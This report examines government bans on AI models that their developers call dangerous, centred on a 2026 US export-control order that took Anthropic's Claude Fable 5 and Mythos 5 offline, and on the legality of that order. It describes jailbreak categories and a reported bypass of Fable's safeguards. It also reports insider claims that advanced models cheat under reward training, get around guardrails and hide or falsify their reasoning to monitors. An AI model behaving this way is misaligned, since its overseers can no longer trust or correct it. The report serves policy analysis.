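# Government bans on AI models that their developers describe as dangerous

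## What counts as banning an AI model, and why do developers call their own models dangerous?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also publish warnings about them. The warnings mostly concern what a malicious user could do with the model, such as breaking into computer networks or working on a biological weapon. A government can treat such a warning as a reason to stop the company from offering the model. The leading case is a United States order of 12 June 2026, which led the company Anthropic to take two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The government lifted the order 18 days later. The episode started a continuing debate about whether governments should have this power and what evidence should justify using it.

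### Models, weights and safeguards

The models in dispute are general-purpose, meaning that a single model can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about biology. A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the most advanced ones of its time, so an unchanged model stops being a frontier model once newer ones are far more capable.

A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keep the weights of their frontier models on servers they control or rent, and customers send requests to those servers and receive answers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, turn away particular customers and switch a model off for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and a government cannot retrieve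 the copies by a later order.

Running the model on its own servers also lets a developer add safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the several layers Anthropic uses for that model. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses past use for patterns of abuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen a conversation as it happens and block the model from answering when they detect a harmful task. A blocked request goes to a weaker model instead. Hacking skills are dual-use, so a company looking for holes in its own software may type much the same words as a criminal looking for holes in someone else's. Anthropic therefore built in what it calls a safety margin by setting the classifiers to block many requests that it believed harmless, and it accepted that this would frustrate some legitimate users.

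A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, usually by phrasing a request unusually. A minor jailbreak yields only answers that the safeguards block as a precaution and that are probably harmless. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so knowing that a jailbreak exists is of little use until someone measures how much it unlocks.

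Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks measures both breadth and how far the unlocked output takes an attacker beyond existing tools. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would gain an attacker nothing today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

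### From refusing to buy to prohibiting

Governments have weaker and stronger ways of acting against a model. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | What the state does | A ban? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal to buy | Stops using the model in its own work | No |
| Request to delay | Asks the developer to postpone or stage a release | No |
| Licence requirement | Forbids access for some or all users without a permit | Yes, if it stops the developer offering the model to them |
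| Suspension | Orders the model off the market for a time or until the developer meets a condition | Yes |
| Permanent prohibition | Orders the model off the market for good | Yes |

In this report, a "ban" is any state order that stops a model from reaching some or all users, even briefly. A licence requirement counts if it has this effect.

The lower rungs are less distinct than the table suggests. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models in early 2026 and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to supply its models for surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that operate without human control. Cutting its own use is a customer's choice, but the label goes further. Francesco Bailo of the University of Sydney explained in Asia Times that it would require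 military contractors to sever ties with Anthropic. Contractors could still keep Claude if they gave up their military work, so the label works through government spending and falls just short of a ban.

Requests are harder to classify. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of its model GPT-5.6, and OpenAI settled on a release in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A company can in principle decline a request, but OpenAI received this one just after the government had forced a rival's two newest models offline, which must have made declining look risky. Some requests will therefore have the same effect as a ban. It still makes sense to keep them out of the definition, because a request leaves no order for the company to challenge in court.

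A licence requirement can have the same effect as a suspension. The June directive required a licence only for access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody.

A model is not banned when its own developer withholds it, even if the developer calls it dangerous. GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, the two best-known models described as too dangerous to release, were both withheld by their developers.

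### Developers' warnings from GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in plausible prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but believed that withholding the weights would limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

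OpenAI then released larger versions in steps and published the full model in November 2019. By then, its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers never agreed on how to judge the episode. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted on the site of the machine-learning group fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for releasing the model but did not claim to give a final answer. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some in the field considered the delay a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The lack of strong evidence of misuse does not settle the disagreement, because one would expect little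 misuse whether the caution worked or the model had never been very dangerous.

By 2025 developers routinely gave such warnings when they released models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Several companies also added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Many developers likewise warn only that they cannot rule out a danger, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model poses it.

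Anthropic warned about its own model on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a video program, that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and other partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

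Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical and safety report that accompanied the announcement, attributes this decision largely to the model's hacking skills. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The same document concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low". That conclusion covers chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of AI research. It does not cover hacking, so it does not contradict the reason given for the decision.

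Developers call their own models dangerous partly because they expect others to catch up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangers, said in April that the message was "not about the model or Anthropic" and that the world had to prepare for such abilities to become broadly available within 6, 12 or 24 months. *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* quotes him alongside outside experts who expected the same. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in 2019, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote its GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. Developers also want rules. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding regulation in a June 2026 essay, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. That headline implies suspicion about the companies' motives. Both were preparing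 to sell shares to the public, and a warning about a product's power also advertises it, which makes the warning weaker evidence of danger.

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Training by reward, in which a model learns from whatever scores well, had made models better at cheating, including by getting around safety guardrails. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false version of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to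 keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anonymous employees do not speak for their companies, so their doubts are not a public or official warning from the developer. Their doubts point to a model that its own developer cannot control, whereas the danger OpenAI described with GPT-2 in 2019, like the worry about Mythos Preview, was a malicious customer. An order that only stops the developer from offering an uncontrollable model to customers would leave it running inside the company.

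A developer may also keep a model internal for reasons other than danger. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff made heavy use of a stronger model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

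### What a warning can mean

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that the company would soon release it broadly. At first, only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The announcement is consistent because a developer can mean three different things by calling a model dangerous. It may mean that the model has a dangerous capability, which is the ability to do something harmful, whoever has access to it. It may mean that the model would be dangerous without safeguards. Or it may mean that the model is dangerous in the form that customers use.

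Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why it matters which of these a developer has said, because they are two forms of one model, with the same weights. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) covers both. It gave Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's hacking abilities the strongest overall of any model it had evaluated, which is a statement about capability. The company also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological and chemical weapons. Its warning about Fable 5, the public version, was conditional. It said that people could misuse the model's abilities to cause serious damage if there were no safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes this warning.

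However, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 as released gave an attacker no more help with hacking than Claude Opus 4.8 did, an older and weaker model already on the market. In all its tests of hacking ability, the classifiers had fired consistently and passed the work to Opus 4.8.

An official who cites the strength of Mythos 5 as grounds for withdrawing Fable 5 therefore also needs evidence that Fable 5's safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak for hacking would be such evidence, since anyone who knew it would in effect have Mythos 5. A narrow jailbreak would be much weaker evidence. Theft of the weights would be worse than either jailbreak, because the thief could run the model without classifiers.

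The distinction does not settle the argument in the developer's favor, though. The claim that Fable 5 was safe as released rested on safeguards that Anthropic had designed and judged adequate itself, and Anthropic stood to profit from the release. It described breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult", not impossible. A government may reasonably accept a company's warnings without taking its reassurances on trust, but it cannot reasonably treat those warnings as if they were already findings about the product on sale.

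The right response also depends on what the developer's warning means. If the model has a dangerous capability, it needs testing and tight security around its weights. If the danger depends on missing safeguards, a government can require safeguards and inspect them. A government has a direct reason to take a model away from its users only if the model is dangerous as released.

### Law, justification and cost

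Whether a government should be able to ban a model because its developer calls it dangerous is partly a legal question. Officials need a law that gives them the power to impose the ban, and they must stay within the limits of that law and the constitution. A ban can be unlawful even when the danger is real, if the legislature never granted that power.

Whether a lawful order is also justified depends on how likely and how grave a harm must be before the state may stop a company that has not yet hurt anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded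 in technical facts". It objected that the June directive did not meet that standard.

A ban takes the model away from attackers, but also from hospitals, software firms and the security staff who use it to find flaws before attackers do. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, argued after the June directive that every technology carries risk, and that the question is whether a given restriction meaningfully reduces that risk or mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer. If attackers can switch to a model of similar ability while defenders obey the order, even a lawful, well-intentioned ban can leave everyone less secure.

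## What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday and had switched both off by that Friday night. Letters from the US Commerce Department and Anthropic's own announcements establish the main dates. Accounts of the private conversations come mostly from unnamed people on one side or the other, and they conflict on important points, such as whether Anthropic refused to fix a problem or never had the chance.

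| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event | How firm the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Documented |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers have got past Fable's safeguards | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, before the letter | Officials ask Anthropic to withdraw Fable | Both sides agree on the request but not on its terms |
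| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the June directive | Documented; the exact minute comes from Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | Documented; the hour comes from press reports |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 | Documented |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls on both models | Documented |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Documented |

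### From the launch to Amazon's report

Before Fable came out, some officials were worried about who would end up with access to Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other press accounts named as the firm, denied any link to China.

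In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic wrote that models of the Mythos class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but that its new safeguards were now robust enough for a general release. It reported that outsiders in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws, had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt, so officials who read the post had reason to think the safeguards might fail.

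It is unclear how far the government had agreed to the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the date several times and that they did not object. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release. According to several Fox Business sources, officials had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test case for the president's new executive order on AI security, which set up a voluntary process. These accounts are compatible, because officials could have let the launch proceed while expecting Anthropic to be unusually responsive if anything went wrong.

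Within two days, Amazon researchers testing Fable found a way around its safeguards and wrote a report. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Anthropic says that Fable identified several software vulnerabilities in the tests and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the White House had asked.

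According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, the finding reached the cabinet partly by chance. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had contacted senior officials by Friday morning. Amazon confirmed none of this, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

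### Two accounts of 12 June

The fullest version of the government's case came the next day from David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and still co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. His account was second-hand, setting out what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had found a way through the barrier between the consumer product and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or take the model down, and that he refused. Officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Sacks, and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He thought Anthropic had put keeping its product online ahead of safety,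 and he denied that the order was connected to the company's earlier quarrels with the administration.

An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official spoke of a loss of trust.

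Sources close to Anthropic give a different account, in which the first contact came later. They say the government called at 1 pm, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable (and Mythos, in the account Axios heard). They deny that Anthropic ever refused to fix anything. In its statement that evening, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had so far received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. It had looked at what it believed was the underlying report, and said the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

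Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable before using any legal power, and that Anthropic did not withdraw it. They disagree about when the talks began, whether officials offered the option of repairing Fable instead, and what evidence officials provided. An official told Fox Business that Amodei could not be reached, while a source close to Anthropic said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

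The charge that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak looks weak, whichever timetable is right. The eventual fix required training a new classifier, and the models were offline for more than two weeks while Anthropic did that and negotiated. Nobody could have trained and tested a classifier on a Friday afternoon, so an instruction to fix or withdraw the models was in practice an instruction to withdraw them. The complaint that Anthropic would not pause is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had itself warned about the model without safeguards, and a credible partner had just reported a gap in those safeguards. Taking Fable offline for a weekend to find out how large the gap was would have lost the company money and embarrassed it, but Anthropic could have reversed the decision by Monday. However, Anthropic believed it already knew the gap was small, and the government had given it no details that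 might have changed its mind.

In an interview that Axios posted on 19 June, President Donald Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and responded very quickly once the order arrived. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reported the remarks while both models were still offline. Trump was describing Anthropic's conduct after the order, so he did not strictly contradict his officials, who had complained about its earlier conduct. Although he did not regard the company as a security threat, it remained under a national security order for another 11 days.

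### What the order required

The June directive was an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence for a named activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. Bloomberg saw a copy, and *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) carries Bloomberg's report. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

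The sentence covered every user outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it. Herrera and Nolan take the first group to include Americans travelling abroad. The second included Anthropic's foreign employees, who lost the right to use the models they had helped to build. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is a separate legal question.

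The order did not cover Americans in the United States. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Americans lost access anyway because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. A billing address or internet connection can suggest a customer's country, but it does not show their citizenship. Anthropic could have faced prosecution for each foreign national it failed to block.

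Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, remarks in passing in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that Anthropic's shutdown of access may also have served a political purpose. A worldwide shutdown drew more protest than a partial one would have. But he offers no evidence that Anthropic could have complied more narrowly that night. The government can hardly have been surprised by the result, since officials had asked for Fable's complete removal that same afternoon. When Anthropic declined, they chose a more narrowly worded order that produced the removal anyway.

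### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including his criteria for lifting the requirement and who in the administration would decide. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) shows how little Congress knew at that point, since its members were still asking whether officials had requested a voluntary pause and what technical evaluation lay behind the order. An Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul that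 day that he was very confident the models would return within days, but they stayed offline for nearly two more weeks.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide the model to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that he saw "significant progress" and had found appropriate safeguards in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable did not change.

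Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him attributing the decision to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them. Diversion is the export-control term for goods or technology reaching someone who should not have them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, with the big cloud platforms to follow. Not all former users regained access to Mythos 5. Although the licence requirement had gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners at home and abroad.

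Anthropic's announcement of 30 June is the most detailed account of what had changed. The only change to Fable itself was the new classifier. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and that the remaining cases yield nothing detailed enough to help an attacker. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. At launch, the classifiers had intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic published no comparable figure for the new version, so readers cannot tell how large the increase is.

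The other changes concern Anthropic's relationship with the government:

- **Early access.** Before the broad release of a model that advances national-security-relevant abilities, selected agencies can test both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's staff working alongside them.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test each new safeguard, and send them its threat reports before publishing them.
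- **Joint research.** The company will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for official testing.

Anthropic also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard, and began drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

It is hard to tell how much of this the government obtained by its order. Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of new proposals and existing work, and it had been letting US agencies test models before release for nearly two years. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. Neither side has published a list of conditions. In September Lutnick said "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back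 on the right side" with Trump administration* (2026), which credits the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown with doing much to repair the relationship.

The classifier alone probably does not explain the reversal. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for frontier models, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and CAISI's own words would be better evidence. If the summary is fair, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards already in place when Lutnick signed the order. And if the press was right that officials first demanded safeguards nobody could bypass, they settled for much less, since the repair targets one technique.

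### Did the government act on Anthropic's warnings?

Both critics and supporters of the order have treated it as the government taking Anthropic at its word. Testing that interpretation requires distinguishing between what Lutnick wrote in the letter, what officials told reporters, and what commentators inferred.

The only ground Lutnick gave in the letter was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Reuters saw a copy, and Dawn carried its story as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, working from the same letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the regulation he relied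 on allows this kind of notice where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. Lutnick therefore stated the conclusion the regulation requires without the facts that would support it, which is consistent with both reports. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported any mention in the letter of Anthropic's public warnings.

The stated ground also fits the jailbreak poorly, because Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but the order covered Mythos 5 as well. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking safeguards anyway, so a flaw in Fable's is no reason to withdraw it from its vetted partners. Concern about who those partners were would be a reason, and that concern predated Fable. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials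 never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Concern about access would also fit the way the models returned, because Mythos 5, the less guarded one, came back first, to American organisations that the government had approved. But officials may have named both models simply because they share the same weights and the letter was sent in a hurry.

Officials gave reporters several reasons for the order, citing the jailbreak and, more often, Anthropic's response to it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to an "attitude fix" (quoted in Willison, 2026). One official said the government had left rival models alone because none of them surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. This judgment about what the model can do matches Anthropic's own claims, but the official did not cite them as the source.

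The only explanation from a named official came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified before a House committee. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require them to. His account does not explain the timing. Jassy called on a Thursday and the letter came the next day, so the government either evaluated Fable in about a day or had done so before the call, in which case it is odd that nobody objected to the launch.

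Sacks came closest to using the warnings as a reason. The blog post *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage from his account. He asked readers to keep in mind that Anthropic had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and had asked for it to be regulated. He concluded that the company therefore had a responsibility to the public to patch any vulnerability in Fable's safeguards, "big or small". But his evidence that something had gone wrong was the jailbreak, not the warnings. He was also an adviser giving his own understanding a day later, not the official who signed the order.

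Commentators explicitly linked the order to Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos, which officials had not done. The technology writer Dare Obasanjo, quoted on the same blog, called export controls "totally reasonable" if Mythos was as powerful and dangerous as Anthropic said, but thought that barring the company's foreign employees looked more like retaliation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that only two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay that called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat from frontier models. He had asked for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. However, officials did not mention the essay in any of their reported explanations, and the NSA was reportedly asking for controls before he published it.

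The government gave the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence as its reason for the order. The evidence does not show that it banned the models because Anthropic had called them dangerous, though the company's warnings very likely made the order easier to impose. Anthropic had said that Fable would be dangerous without its safeguards, and Amazon then reported a way around them. An official who believed both statements, and did not ask how much the bypass unlocked, had a simple case for acting that night. It is impossible to say whether the same official would have acted if Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos, because Amazon and the intelligence agencies had their own reasons for concern.

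## Did US export law allow the order?

Lutnick based his order on export law, not on a law about dangerous products. The order was therefore lawful only if letting a foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 counts as an export and the provisions he cited cover an order that broad. Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Its authority was strongest over the model weights, which customers never receive, but the order stopped people from using the models, where its authority was weakest.

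### How export controls reach a single company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of "items", a term that covers goods, software and technology. The act, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), gives "export" two main meanings. The first is sending an item out of the country in any manner. The second, called a deemed export, covers only the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Citizens, permanent residents and some protected groups, such as refugees, are not foreign persons.

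The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. According to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these rules cover nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of American origin abroad. Most of these items can be exported without a licence. An exporter needs one only when another rule requires it, usually because the item is on a control list or because of who will receive it. The Biden administration wrote a list entry for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, so Lutnick had to find his authority elsewhere.

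He used an is-informed letter. Congress authorised BIS to use such letters to tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, mostly about sales to particular Chinese customers. The letters often come before broader public rules.

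BIS has a well-established power to write to a single company and require a licence for an export, but it cannot use such a letter to change what counts as an export.

### Weights, outputs and access

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separated three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any use of the running model. He called the legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He wrote this on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer its legal basis.

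Weights are the easiest case. Sending them abroad transmits an item out of the country, and letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco inspect them is probably a release of technology. The second point is less certain because the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Export* (section 734.13) defines this kind of domestic release, a "deemed export", as covering technology or source code, "but not object code". Object code is the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read, and weights are similar in that respect. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI.

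An export control on model weights would barely affect customers, because the weights stay on the servers. Rozenshtein noted that it would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

The government has a cleverer argument based on the model's outputs, which doesn't require showing that the user received any part of the model. The act defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". If Fable tells a user in Minsk how to build a hacking tool that export rules already control, the answer itself may be technology, and Anthropic has certainly released it, because the user can read it on the screen.

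The export regulations cover very few of a model's answers. They exclude information that does not meet their definition of technology, and that must include nearly everything people ask a general-purpose model to write. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, adds that Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves, without mentioning individual outputs or identifying the controlled items those outputs would help someone make. Rozenshtein argued that to justify cutting off all foreign users because of some outputs, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop those outputs. If Anthropic fairly reported CAISI's opinion of the safeguards, the department's own testers did not support that claim.

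In practice, the order ended access to the model. A user with access receives only text and never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that the export rules suit discrete transfers, such as handing over a file, but fit a continuously available service awkwardly.

Lutnick's letter invoked definitions of export that include sending the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The legal arguments differ for people inside and outside the country.

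For foreign nationals in the United States, the order's legality depends on whether Anthropic "released" technology to them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Release*, technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology with them in speech or writing. BIS rewrote these definitions in 2016. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*, the change made clear that the exporter must actually reveal the controlled information, and that "theoretical or potential access alone" is not necessarily enough. The Harvard essay omits "necessarily" and treats potential access as no release. The word leaves Commerce a little room to argue that access alone can count, but it is hard to say what technology a person learns about Fable through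 ordinary use, such as asking it to debug a spreadsheet.

For a user abroad, the question is whether Anthropic sent the model out of the country. BIS had addressed similar questions in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises. In 2009 it concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers make with it and send abroad. In 2011 it said such a company needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can access customers' controlled data. In 2014, in the opinion closest to the Fable case, BIS found no export of software when people use a program in the cloud without downloading it. Latham & Watkins credits that opinion with letting online software companies grow without having to treat every customer interaction as a possible export.

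These opinions do not bind Commerce permanently. They are specific to their facts, BIS never intended them as a complete set of rules for the cloud, and an agency may change its position. But the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026, and companies had relied on them for more than a decade. Reversing them in a private letter to one firm left other companies unsure which rule applied.

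Commerce would most likely reply that access to a model leaks technology if enough answers amount to a rough copy of the model. In a practice called distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which copies some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with the object-code exclusion. The regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to source code.

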